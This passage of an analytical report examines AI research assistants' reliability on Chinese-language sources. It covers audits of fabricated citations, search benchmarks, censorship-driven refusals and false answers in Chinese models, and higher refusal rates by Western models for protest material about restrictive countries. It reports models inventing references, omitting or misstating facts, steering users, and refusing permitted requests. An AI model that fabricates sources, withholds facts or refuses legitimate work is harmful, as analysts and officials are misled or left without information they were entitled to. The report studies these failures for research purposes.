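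These low rates exclude the unknown group, which made up 10–20% of the addresses the three models proposed. A Chinese government site that blocks or times out would usually fall into this group, so the tool would not label it hallucinated. But it would still label a deleted page hallucinated if nobody had archived it. An assistant that relied on the tool might then replace a real Chinese source with an English summary because the summary's link works. Automatic correction could therefore reduce both broken links and coverage of closed systems, though the experiment did not test for this.

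### Invented works

Academic references are easier to check than web pages because large databases list most published papers. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four academic fields and checked the 69,557 results against three such databases. The models wrote the references from memory. The reported share of invented references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

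These rates depend heavily on what counts as a match. Naser gave each reference a score from 0 to 100:

score = 0.6 × title similarity + 0.2 × author overlap + 0.2 × year agreement

The headline rates count every reference scoring below 80 as hallucinated. But 58% of those references scored between 65 and 79, and an automated web check of 75 references in that range found 71 to be real. With the threshold at 65, the rates fall to between 9.3% and 23.8%. Only 6% of the "hallucinated" references, or about 2.5% of all references, resembled no known publication.

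Translated titles are a particular problem for this method. Suppose a database lists a real Chinese paper as "Subsidy policy for fuel cell vehicles in Sichuan" and a model cites it as "Fuel cell vehicle subsidies in Sichuan province". Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share divided by the number of different words in both combined, here 4/11, or 36%. Even with the right authors and year, the citation scores 0.6 × 36 + 20 + 20 = 62, so the method classes it as invented at either threshold. But a reference with a real title, the right year and entirely false authors scores 80 and passes.

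Naser also found that when at least three models produced the same title, it matched a real publication 95.6% of the time, compared with 16.5% for titles that only one model produced. Agreement between models is therefore a useful filter for well-known papers. It would work less well for an obscure Chinese or Russian paper, which may be real even if only one model was trained on text that mentions it.

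### Invented references in published papers

Some invented references get past authors and editors. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, a collection of journal articles. They estimate that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 references to works that do not exist, assuming that trends up to August continued for the rest of the year.

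The researchers searched for every title in academic databases and then on Google Scholar, and measured how many had no match, without trying to decide whether each reference was invented. Some real references had already failed to match before language models came into wide use, so the researchers counted only the increase since then. By August 2025, the increase was 0.21% of references on the biology server bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on the social science server SSRN.

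This design reduces an error that affects other audits of foreign sources. Databases may lack a Russian journal, but they also lacked it before language models, so subtracting the earlier rate removes most of the error. Some would remain if authors had started to cite such journals more often, for example because AI had made them easier to find and translate.

Fabricated references in published papers can also mislead AI research assistants. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works on Google Scholar that exist only as references in other papers. An assistant that looks up a fabricated reference there may take the entry as confirmation that the work exists. The researchers' own method can make the same mistake because it accepts a title if several papers cite it consistently.

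### How an estimate of 17% became 0.14%

In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to no identifiable work. In November he replaced this result with a new audit, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), which found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

The first audit used a program to extract references from PDF files, a process that often loses the spaces between words. Many references include a DOI, a permanent code for a publication, and the program often joined the DOI to the text after it. The longer code matched nothing, so the program reported the reference as fabricated. In other cases, it seems to have mistaken fragments of tables and captions for references. It extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers.

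For the new audit, İlter read the references from the papers' original source files and manually reviewed the 326 doubtful ones. Of the 939 citations that the first audit had flagged as phantoms, 731 matched entries in the papers' reference lists, none of them fabricated. Nine of the 13 actual fabrications were in papers that the first audit's program had failed to read.

Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. Two of them had the correct identifier of the real paper they distorted, so both would have passed a link checker.

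In his first audit, İlter argued that 17% was a lower bound because some of the citations he could not classify were probably invented too. He has withdrawn both the figure and the argument. His new audit separates works that a complete search did not find from works that the program could not check. The archive test needs the same distinction for Chinese pages, since a time-out does not show that a page is missing.

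The 0.14% rate is compatible with the much higher rates for AI-generated answers because people write many of the references in published papers themselves and can remove AI-fabricated ones before publication. The new audit is also limited because one person reviewed the verdicts, which an AI assistant had helped prepare, and the papers come from a single field.

### Real pages that do not support the claim

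A citation can link to a real page that doesn't support the claim it is attached to. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues tested how often this happens by putting 303 questions to public AI search tools and deep research agents in August 2025. They split each answer into statements, downloaded the listed sources, and had GPT-5 judge whether each source supported each statement.

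A statement is unsupported if none of the listed sources backs it up. Citation accuracy is the share of citations that point to a source supporting the statement. An answer can have no unsupported statements and still have low citation accuracy if the right sources are in the list but the assistant cites the wrong ones.

| System | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
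| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| You.com deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Bing Chat, ordinary search | 23.1% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4.5, ordinary search | 47.0% | 39.8% |

About a fifth of even the best agent's citations were wrong, a higher rate than that of hallucinated URLs for any system in the archive test. Citations that don't support their claims may therefore be a larger problem than invented URLs, though the two studies used different questions and systems.

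The highest rates should be read with caution. Perplexity's reports averaged about 30 statements and six citations, and 58% of the citations were accurate. Each report therefore had three or four accurate citations, yet almost none of the relevant statements had support. Both figures can be right only if most of the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge, GPT-5, rated irrelevant to the question. The paper also gives two values for Gemini's citation accuracy, 50.3% in its table and 40.3% in its text. GPT-5's judgments agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.62 on 100 checks), and its own agent was among those it judged.

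Inaccessible sources can distort this test too. The researchers could not download about 15% of the pages, because of paywalls or errors, and left them out. A statement supported only by one of those pages would count as unsupported. The share of unreadable pages could be much higher for a report based on WeChat articles and provincial government sites.

### Comparisons by language and country

It is not known whether assistants invent Chinese or Russian sources more often than English ones, because no study has compared them adequately.

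The closest study to this topic is *Geographic Variation in LLM DOI Fabrication* (2025), which asked four models for research about ten countries, including China but not Russia. Each request required 20 references with DOIs. The share of DOIs that failed was about 48% for the United Kingdom, 50% for South Korea, and over 80% for India and Bangladesh. For China and Brazil together, the share reached about 73% with the worst model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

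These figures are weak evidence about the language of the sources, because the researchers varied the country named in the question, and a paper about China may well be in English. They also checked the DOIs only with Crossref, one of several agencies that register them, so a valid DOI from another agency could count as invented. Some real papers have no DOI, and a model that has to supply one may attach a false DOI to a real paper. The models are also old and worked without search.

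*Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) found the opposite, with more fabrication for richer countries. But it measured invented statistics, not citations, and its scoring favoured poorer countries by making small numbers easier to get right. Ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš compared 30 languages in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, but they too studied errors in answers, not invented sources.

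Naser's comparison by developer's country is also inconclusive. The two Chinese models in his audit had an average rate of 37%, compared with 42% for the seven American ones, but the Chinese models differed widely, at 28.9% for DeepSeek and 47.2% for Kimi. The comparison also groups models by who built them, not by the sources they cited.

Morozova, in *Generative AI Models and Fake Bibliographic Information in Scholarly Publications* (2026), checked the reference lists of published Russian-language works and found invented references increasingly often, including in peer-reviewed journals. This shows that the problem exists in Russian, but not whether it is worse than in English.

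There is better evidence that language affects which real documents an assistant cites. In XBCP, citation precision fell when the evidence was not in English. To compare fairly how often assistants invent citations, researchers would need to give the same assistants matched questions about Chinese, Russian and English sources, and have people in each country check the web addresses that would not load from abroad.

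## Chinese and foreign assistants compared on Chinese information

An analyst who worries that ChatGPT or Gemini will miss Chinese sources could ask a Chinese assistant instead. The main ones include ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Baidu's Ernie, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and DeepSeek. They might search the Chinese web better, and some of their owners run platforms that block foreign crawlers. But Chinese rules require them to restrict political content. A Chinese assistant could therefore find a source that a foreign one misses and still leave it out of the answer.

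### BrowseComp-ZH

*BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, April 2025), the best-known test of how well assistants search the Chinese web, contains 289 hard questions written in Chinese. Ten experts wrote the questions, starting each one from a short fact, such as a name or date, and combining several clues that led to it. One question asks for a form of painting that began in the Yuan dynasty, that a famous artist supposedly invented after drinking, and that a province listed as cultural heritage between 2010 and 2015.

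The experts tried three sets of keywords on Baidu, Bing and Google, and rewrote a question if the answer appeared on the first page of results. This gave them 480 questions. They dropped 76 that a colleague could solve within ten minutes using a search engine, and another 115 that had more than one possible answer.

| Assistant | Country | Rounds of searching | Correct | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
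| OpenAI deep research | United States | Several | 42.9% | 9% |
| Doubao, deep search | China | Several | 26.0% | 61% |
| Perplexity, research mode | United States | Several | 22.6% | 53% |
| Yuanbao | China | One | 12.2% | 56% |
| Kimi, deep think | China | One | 8.0% | 58% |
| DeepSeek, deep think | China | One | 7.6% | 65% |

The Chinese assistants had no general advantage on the Chinese web. The number of search rounds seems to have mattered more than the company's nationality. Doubao answered about ten more questions than Perplexity, while OpenAI's agent answered about 49 more than Doubao. OpenAI's agent was also much better at identifying which of its answers were right.

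DeepSeek-R1 answered 23.2% of the questions from memory, but DeepSeek's assistant answered only 7.6% with search on. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unreliable search results overrode what the model already knew. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers tested the model directly without search but used DeepSeek's consumer product with search. They also told the model, but not the assistant, to answer from its own knowledge instead of refusing.

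A later experiment supports their explanation. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) used the English questions from BrowseComp-Plus but removed every document that supported the right answer, leaving only irrelevant or misleading ones. Six models, all Chinese, did worse with search than without it. On average, the share of questions they answered correctly in at least one of four attempts fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2% with it. Bad search results can therefore make a model miss questions it would answer correctly without search.

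DeepSeek has since moved to searching in several steps. In its own comparison, reported in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the new method beat a single retrieval on 110 of 196 easy factual questions, lost on 43 and tied on the rest.

### Newer scores and what they measure

Scores on BrowseComp-ZH have risen quickly. By early 2026, Chinese developers were reporting about 70%. LLM Stats' *BrowseComp-zh* leaderboard lists Alibaba's Qwen3.5 at 70.3%, and *SearchArt* (2026) lists Z.ai's GLM 5 at 72.7%. In July, the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gave 75.0% for another Alibaba model. In October, a comparison in *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) listed DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 85.4% and Google's older Gemini 3 Pro at 60.2%.

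These figures suggest that Chinese models have caught up with or passed the American systems of 2025. They leave out the newest American models, so they do not show that Chinese models now search the Chinese web better than the best American ones. Developers also use different search tools and settings, which can change a score considerably.

Part of the rise comes from models answering from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that Kimi K2.6 answered 62.0% of the BrowseComp-ZH questions without any search, although this counts a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. In the original test, the best model without search, OpenAI's o1, scored 29.1%. Agents can also find a benchmark's questions and answers online. Pang and colleagues block searches that name the benchmark and sites that host such datasets, but other developers may not.

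*LiveBrowseComp* reduces the effect of memory by using 335 new questions that depend on little-known facts from the previous 90 days. No model answered more than 2% of them without search. With search, scores were about 25 to 40 points lower than on the older English benchmark, even though people needed similar effort on both. The new questions do not focus on the Chinese web, so they cannot show how much of the 85.4% would remain on a similar test there.

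Even a perfect score on BrowseComp-ZH would be weak evidence that an assistant can do policy research. Only 3.5% of its questions, or about ten, concern policy and law, compared with 15.6% on film and television. Each question has one short answer and at least one web page that confirms it. The benchmark therefore does not test whether an assistant can find posts behind a login, recover deleted documents or collect all the rules that Sichuan's cities have issued.

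### Ordinary questions and the problem of "no"

Most people ask easier questions than those in BrowseComp-ZH. In *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) put 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese search logs to three search engines that operate in China, the AI summaries on those engines, and three Chinese models without search. For the search engines, they simulated a user who accepts the first result that gives a clear yes or no.

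| System | Gave a clear answer | Correct when clear | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, search results | 95.5% | 75.2% | 71.8% |
| Bing China, search results | 92.2% | 74.5% | 68.7% |
| Bing China, AI summary | 82.5% | 74.3% | 61.3% |
| Baidu, AI summary | 79.1% | 73.8% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, no search | 75.6% | 73.2% | 55.3% |
| Qwen-Max, no search | 42.7% | 78.9% | 33.7% |

Baidu did only slightly better than the Chinese version of Microsoft's Bing, and the AI summaries were no more accurate than the ordinary results. The systems differed mainly in how often they gave a clear answer.

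All the systems did much worse when the right answer was "no". The search engines were right on more than 88% of the "yes" questions but only 32–45% of the "no" questions, and the AI summaries were right on less than 60% of the "no" questions. A system that always said "yes" would have been right on 69% of all the questions, not far below the accuracy of most systems when they gave a clear answer.

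One possible reason is that web pages more often confirm a claim than deny it. If the analyst asks whether Sichuan has paid its truck subsidies and the answer is no, the assistant may find many pages announcing the scheme and none reporting that the province has not paid.

More than half the questions were about health, so the study provides little evidence about political censorship. DeepSeek-R1 also produced the answer key from passages that people had marked as relevant. People checked small samples of its labels and mostly agreed with them, but some errors probably remain.

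### What Chinese assistants can reach

A Chinese assistant could have two advantages in reaching sources. It could fetch pages from inside China, where far more government websites load than abroad. It could also search its owner's platforms directly. For example, Tencent owns Yuanbao and WeChat, and ByteDance owns Doubao and Douyin.

Baidu's Ernie could use Baidu's index, which outsiders have found hard to copy. *Let LLMs Take on the Latest Challenges!* (2024), which introduced a Chinese question-answering benchmark, used Google and Bing but not Baidu, because Baidu's content was difficult to scrape.

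It is unclear how much Chinese assistants benefit from these advantages. A fair test would be to ask Yuanbao and a foreign assistant for the same WeChat articles, including some published only on WeChat, but no such comparison seems to be public. Any advantage may also be limited to each company's own platforms. Alibaba's map service, for instance, often rejected requests from agents running on Tencent's cloud.

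Chinese tools can also have unexpected gaps. In *WeChat's OpenClaw Scales the Great Firewall* (Colville), a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, describes trying QClaw in spring 2026. QClaw, which users can control through WeChat, is Tencent's version of the free AI agent OpenClaw. It could not open Xinhua or People's Daily, the two most authoritative official outlets, although both are easy to read from abroad. It blocked the Guardian, Reuters and CNN but could read full BBC articles, even though China has long blocked the BBC.

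According to QClaw's reply to Colville, it had blocked the official outlets "for security reasons". Colville suspects that the authorities fear what an agent could do to those sites, for example through hacking. But models' explanations of their own behaviour are often false, and this was one person's test of one product. The test shows that an assistant's country of origin is a poor guide to what it can open, but it doesn't show what Yuanbao or Doubao can read.

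### Refusals, omissions and false statements

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that threatens national security or harms the country's image. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch. According to CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia, 611 services had registered by November 2025.

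Censorship can affect an answer in three ways.

| Effect | Example | What the reader notices |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A chatbot asks to change the subject when the user mentions Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner | The answer is missing |
| Omission | A model describes China's internet controls without mentioning the Great Firewall | Possibly nothing |
| False statement | A model calls Liu a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons | Nothing, unless the reader knows better |

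The most careful measurements come from Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026). They asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally asking each question 100 times. They drew the topics from human rights reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that China had censored on social media.

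When Pan and Xu asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3%.

DeepSeek's refusal rate understates its problems, because about 22% of its responses were completely inaccurate, meaning they lacked the key facts of the correct answer. The rate was 6–10% for the GPT models and about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM. DeepSeek users would therefore have received wrong answers more often than BaiChuan users, who would often have noticed that the model was withholding something. The researchers counted serious omissions and ordinary mistakes as completely inaccurate, so not all of these answers contained deliberate falsehoods.

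Chinese training text probably explains some but not all of the difference. If it were the main cause, the Chinese models should have behaved much more like the American ones when questioned in English. Asking in English reduced refusals, but by much less than the gap between the Chinese and American models. That gap was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive political questions, so a general lack of ability does not explain it well either.

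ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but ChatGLM also came from an academic project, which may have made it more open. Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved the cause. They compiled the questions in June 2023, and most of the models date from that year, so the percentages may not apply to current products.

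Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, tested five Chinese chatbots on ten false claims that favoured China. The 60 percent fail rate includes refusals and evasions as well as false statements.

| Response | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 40% | 42% |
| Gave no answer | 20% | 25% |
| Corrected the claim | 40% | 33% |

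Some chatbots avoided the question by stating Beijing's position. When Lin and Sadeghi asked whether Taiwan's president had a Chinese identity card, four of the chatbots replied that Taiwan is part of China, without repeating or correcting the false claim that the president had one.

The audit compared Chinese and Western chatbots on only two of the ten claims, which is too little evidence to measure the gap between them. All ten Western chatbots corrected the identity card claim, and nine correctly described a disputed flag-raising on a reef. In NewsGuard's larger audit in 2026, DeepSeek repeated false claims only slightly more often than the two weakest Western chatbots. Censorship may therefore make Chinese assistants differ from foreign ones more clearly in refusals and omissions than in false claims.

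The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders put more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics to DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen for its report *Controlling information in the age of AI*. The report gives examples of the answers but no rates. Asked why the journalist Zhang Zhan was in prison, DeepSeek twice praised China's judiciary as independent without naming her. Qwen called reports of camps for Uyghurs "baseless speculation".

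The group's questions about a local scandal are closer to the Sichuan request. In July 2025, hundreds of Chinese children were found to have lead poisoning from contaminated food. DeepSeek replied that the government was investigating but gave vague answers about who was responsible. A Chinese assistant might therefore help find the terms of Sichuan's subsidies, which are not especially sensitive, but be less reliable on whether officials failed to pay them.

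### Filters in the product and habits in the model

A company can censor its assistant by training the model to avoid certain statements, by adding a filter that checks the question or answer in real time, or by doing both. Anyone who downloads the model gets the effects of its training but not the company's filter.

Users can sometimes see the filtering happen. When Reporters Without Borders asked DeepSeek to list Chinese Nobel laureates, it gave several names, but the whole answer disappeared as it began to write Liu Xiaobo's. Another part of the product had evidently removed text that the model had already produced. Pan and Xu found that Ernie Bot sometimes deleted the whole conversation. Their main experiment measured single responses outside the consumer apps, so its results do not include such deletions.

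*Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project study by Colville, Yang and colleagues, was funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency. It compared two versions of Kimi K2 Thinking by asking them the same questions. One was the downloadable model without web access, and the other was the version on Kimi's international website, which could search the web.

The downloadable model closely followed the government's position on Xinjiang, Taiwan and religious freedom. On some of these subjects, the website gave balanced answers that drew on Human Rights Watch and other foreign sources. On others it began to use foreign sources, then stopped and displayed a refusal. The most likely explanation is that search results partly counteracted the model's tendency to follow the government's position, while a filter blocked some of the resulting answers. Moonshot had registered a filter of this kind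 with the regulator in March 2024. But the website's version had also received extra training, so search may not account for all of the improvement.

The website could steer users even when it did not visibly refuse a request. When the researchers asked for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, its first recommendation was repeatedly a study tour run by two universities, one of which had worked with Xinjiang's government on foreign exchanges. The tour was real, so a link checker would not have flagged the answer.

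An organisation can avoid the company's filter by running a Chinese model on its own computers, and can connect the model to search tools of its choice. This will not remove the refusals and bias built into the model itself. Programmers have released versions of DeepSeek altered to stop refusing, but tests found that these still gave answers shaped by official positions.

The effect of changing languages depends on the product. Reporters Without Borders got almost identical answers in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. But Colville and colleagues found that Qwen3's English answers strongly defended Chinese policy in Xinjiang, while its answers in Thai and Hindi cited criticism from human rights groups. The newer Qwen3 also refused some questions that Qwen2.5 had answered, so newer Chinese models are not necessarily more open.

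### Refusals by Western models

American models also avoid some criticism of the Chinese government. Meta's Oversight Board tested ten models, including two from DeepSeek, and found that they refused to write critical flyers and poems more often when the subject was a country with restrictive speech laws. The board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) gives the results for individual models.

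| Model | Refused: five restrictive countries | Refused: five freer places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 23% |

The DeepSeek models behaved much like Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Llama refused all five requests for a protest flyer against Xi Jinping but never refused to write one against Donald Trump. The testers used the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and switched off the optional content filters, so the refusals probably came from the models themselves. All the requests were in English.

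The Oversight Board's result seems to conflict with that of Pan and Xu, who found far more refusals in Chinese models than in American ones. But Pan and Xu mostly asked for information, while the Oversight Board asked for protest material. For a research assistant, willingness to provide information matters more, and the Chinese models did worse on that.

The refusals do not prove that the models favour restrictive governments. When the Board asked for opinions, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups of countries. When they did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries, usually because of the danger to protesters.

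### Products built on Chinese models

An analyst can encounter these behaviours without choosing a Chinese assistant. Chinese companies release many models that other developers can download and adapt, often under licences that do not require them to name the original. In the first half of 2025, 39% of the adapted models that appeared on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, were based on Qwen.

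Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some built on Chinese models, and found official Chinese influence in all of them. One was a Japanese model that Abeja had built on Qwen2.5. Its answers to questions in Japanese about human rights abuses in Xinjiang listed the allegations alongside Chinese denials, and one answer expressed an inclination to support Beijing's position. The model's output acknowledged Japan's control of the Senkaku Islands when the question used only their Japanese name, but described them as Chinese territory when the question also included the Chinese name.

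Another was NurAI, a Malaysian assistant built on DeepSeek for Muslim users. Its answers to some sensitive questions moved closer to DeepSeek's when the researchers wrote in Chinese or made typing errors. A developer who tested it only with well-written questions in English or Malay could miss this shift.

The researchers asked each question only a few times and chose subjects on which they expected official influence, so their results cannot show how common the problem is in everyday use. The results do show that further training does not reliably remove it. Buyers may also not know which model they are getting. When the San Francisco company Cursor launched its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026, it did not mention that the model was built on Kimi K2.5. Cursor confirmed this only after an independent programmer worked it out.

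## Consequences for intelligence and policy analysis

An AI assistant that misses a source does the most harm when someone acts on its answer. Intelligence agencies and policy researchers already use AI to search, translate and summarise open sources (material anyone can read or buy). The officials who receive their reports will rarely repeat the search.

### How analysts use AI on open sources

The CIA's Open Source Enterprise began in 1941 as a service that translated foreign newspapers and monitored radio. Randy Nixon, while he was its director, told the defence publisher Janes that it was delivering far more material than analysts could get through. He expected language models to summarise the material and pick out what matters.

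The CIA built Osiris, a chatbot for open-source intelligence that writes annotated summaries of public and commercial data and answers analysts' follow-up questions. Bajak (2024) reports in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using it by May 2024. Jennifer Ewbank, a former CIA deputy director, explains in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that Osiris draws on data curated with the help of experts and does not produce analytic products, so a person still writes the assessment. Because specialists helped build the collection, its coverage may differ greatly from that of a public assistant searching the open web, but neither Bajak nor Ewbank gives figures for Chinese or Russian material.

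The agency has since given AI a larger role. Deputy director Michael Ellis said in a speech that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports that some of the projects dealt with translation. Ellis also described planned AI "coworkers" that would help draft key judgments, compare drafts with the agency's standards and flag trends for people to review.

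How much people check AI-generated intelligence varies. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the first AI-generated report as having had no human involvement. Defense One does not mention the report's subject or sources, so the report may not have used open sources. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief says, in a passage on imagery, that some AI-generated products reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. CIA director John Ratcliffe has said that the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach, according to DiMolfetta's *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (2026).

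Human reviewers are better at catching false claims than missing sources, because checking the citations does not reveal sources the assistant never reached. To notice a gap, a reviewer would have to know the subject already or search again using a different method.

Policy researchers often work without a language specialist. Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) compiled the *China x AI Reference list* for people studying Chinese AI policy. They expect that most of their readers can't read Chinese easily, and they consider machine translation useful but imperfect.

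A Chinese assistant may not help much either. *Why DeepSeek Presents Serious Problems for China Researchers*, published in The Diplomat, describes a test from early 2025 in which a writer on China put five questions to DeepSeek in English and Chinese. DeepSeek would not assess the state of China's economy, and the writer found Baidu and ordinary Chinese news sites more informative on the same questions. This was a small test of an early version, but it suggests that an assistant can return less useful information than a plain search under the same censorship.

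### What an empty search shows

Suppose an analyst asks whether a Chinese province runs a certain programme, and the assistant finds nothing. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the programme exists, and let c be the probability that the search would find evidence of it if it did.

The search can come up empty in two ways. Either the programme exists and the search missed it, which has probability p(1 − c), or the programme does not exist, which has probability 1 − p. Together these add up to 1 − pc. The probability that the programme exists after an empty search is therefore:

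p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

Let p be the probability, before a search, that what an analyst is looking for exists, and c the probability that the search would find it if it does. If p is 0.5 and the search finds nothing, the probability that it exists is still 0.05 / 0.55, or 9%, when c is 0.9, but 0.35 / 0.85, or 41%, when c is 0.3. An analyst who assumes c is 0.9 when it is really 0.3 will be far too sure that nothing is there.

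US intelligence analysts must express likelihood in set terms, such as "unlikely" for 20–45% and "likely" for 55–80%. The table gives the term for each result.

| Probability before the search | After an empty search, c = 0.9 | After an empty search, c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2%, almost no chance | 15%, very unlikely |
| 50% | 9%, very unlikely | 41%, unlikely |
| 80% | 29%, unlikely | 74%, likely |

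The mistake matters most in the bottom row, where an analyst with good reason to expect that the programme exists would report that it is unlikely to exist, even though the evidence still makes it likely.

If the programme left only one document, c is the same as coverage. If it left several, the search needs to find only one of them. If the assistant finds each of n documents independently with probability s, then c = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. In the invented example at the start, 20% of the Chinese sources reached the answer. Five such documents would give c = 0.67, and an empty search would lower the probability that the programme exists from 50% to 25%. But if all five are on one government website that blocks foreign visitors, the assistant will find all of them or none. Then c stays at 0.2, and the probability falls only to 44%.

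The value of c also depends on what the analyst is looking for. A province has reason to publicise a subsidy but keep quiet about failing to pay it, so coverage measured on ordinary subjects will be too high for sensitive ones. If officials never put anything about a programme online, c is close to zero and an empty search gives the analyst almost no new information.

The absence of a document can be informative. Brussee and von Carnap inferred the existence of unpublished Chinese policy documents from gaps in the official numbering. A specialist who noticed such a gap would know that a document was missing, though not what was in it, while an assistant might report only that it had found no results.

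An assistant may report that "there is no evidence of such a programme" after a thorough search or a poor one, and the wording may not show which. Its stated confidence is not a reliable guide either, as the XBCP results showed, so the analyst needs a separate estimate of coverage.

The formula assumes that the assistant never reports a programme that does not exist. But assistants sometimes invent sources, so a positive result needs checking too.

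### Official English versions

A search can also find the right document but return the wrong version. Wagner and colleagues warn that official English versions of Chinese government documents sometimes differ meaningfully from the Chinese.

The best-known example is the joint communiqué that established diplomatic relations between the United States and China in 1979. In the English text, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text uses 承认 (*chengren*), which usually means "recognises". The Chinese text of the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué had used a weaker phrase, 认识到 (*renshi dao*), closer to "is aware". An analyst who read only the English would not see why Chinese officials cite the 1979 communiqué as evidence of a commitment that the United States says it never made.

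The difference is famous, so an assistant's training data may describe it. The data is much less likely to cover one altered word in last week's ministry statement. To find that change, the assistant would have to open both versions and compare them, which may be impossible from abroad if one is blocked, as the Supreme People's Court's Chinese site is.

Unofficial translations can mislead when they go out of date. China's most comprehensive standard on the security of generative AI came out in Chinese in May 2025. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, had translated an early draft, and Wagner and colleagues note that the final standard differs. An assistant that searches in English could find the translated draft, quote it accurately and still report that Chinese companies have a duty that the final text changed or dropped.

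Machine translation of the Chinese original would solve much of this problem, because it would at least reveal that the versions differ. It would not reveal why an official chose one term over another. Wagner and colleagues point out that understanding that choice can require knowing what the term means in the party-state's ideology.

### Several outlets, one source

Analysts usually trust a claim more when several outlets report it, but the outlets may all be repeating one source. In 1983 Soviet intelligence planted an anonymous letter in the *Patriot*, an Indian newspaper with Soviet backing. The letter claimed that the United States had created AIDS as a weapon. Two years later a Soviet weekly, *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, repeated the story and cited the *Patriot*. By 1987 the story had appeared in more than 80 countries, and a reader who counted the outlets would have seen what looked like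 wide international confirmation.

Counting copies of one report as independent evidence can make a claim seem much more certain than it is. Suppose each outlet is three times as likely to report a claim if it is true as if it is false, and the claim starts at a 50% probability. One report raises the probability to 75%. Five independent reports multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, and raise it to 99.6%, while five copies of one report leave it at 75%.

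AI research assistants make it easier to mistake copies of one report for independent confirmation. An assistant may attach five links to a sentence, and the reader may take them for five confirmations. Schuster and colleagues found that models can make the same mistake. Translation also hides copying. A simple text comparison will catch a Chinese reprint of a Xinhua story because it shares the original's wording. An English paraphrase in a Pakistani newspaper and a Russian one on a news portal share almost no words with the original or with each other.

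Outlets that cite the same official statement may still add independent evidence, for example when a reporter quotes the Sichuan notice and then calls three truck operators. The analyst has to find out what each outlet checked for itself, and an assistant could help by tracing each report back to the earliest version it can open.

### Several assistants, one index

Checking one assistant's answer against another's helps much less if both depend on the same search index. On 23 May 2024, a fault at Microsoft's Bing also disrupted DuckDuckGo, Ecosia and ChatGPT's web search, because all three relied on Bing. Companies change their search suppliers, so the overlap may be different now, but users can seldom see which index an assistant has searched.

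Suppose several assistants search for evidence of a programme and find nothing. Before the search, the programme had a 50% chance of existing, and if it exists, each assistant had a 30% chance of finding evidence of it. In the first case, the assistants succeed or fail independently. In the second, they share an index that has a 40% chance of containing the evidence, and each has a 75% chance of finding what the index contains (0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3).

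| Assistants that find nothing | Probability the programme exists, independent searches | Probability the programme exists, shared index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 33% | 38% |
| 5 | 14% | 38% |

If the assistants share an index, adding more of them cannot bring the probability below 37.5%, because none of them can find what the index lacks. An analyst who treated five empty searches as independent would put the probability at 14%.

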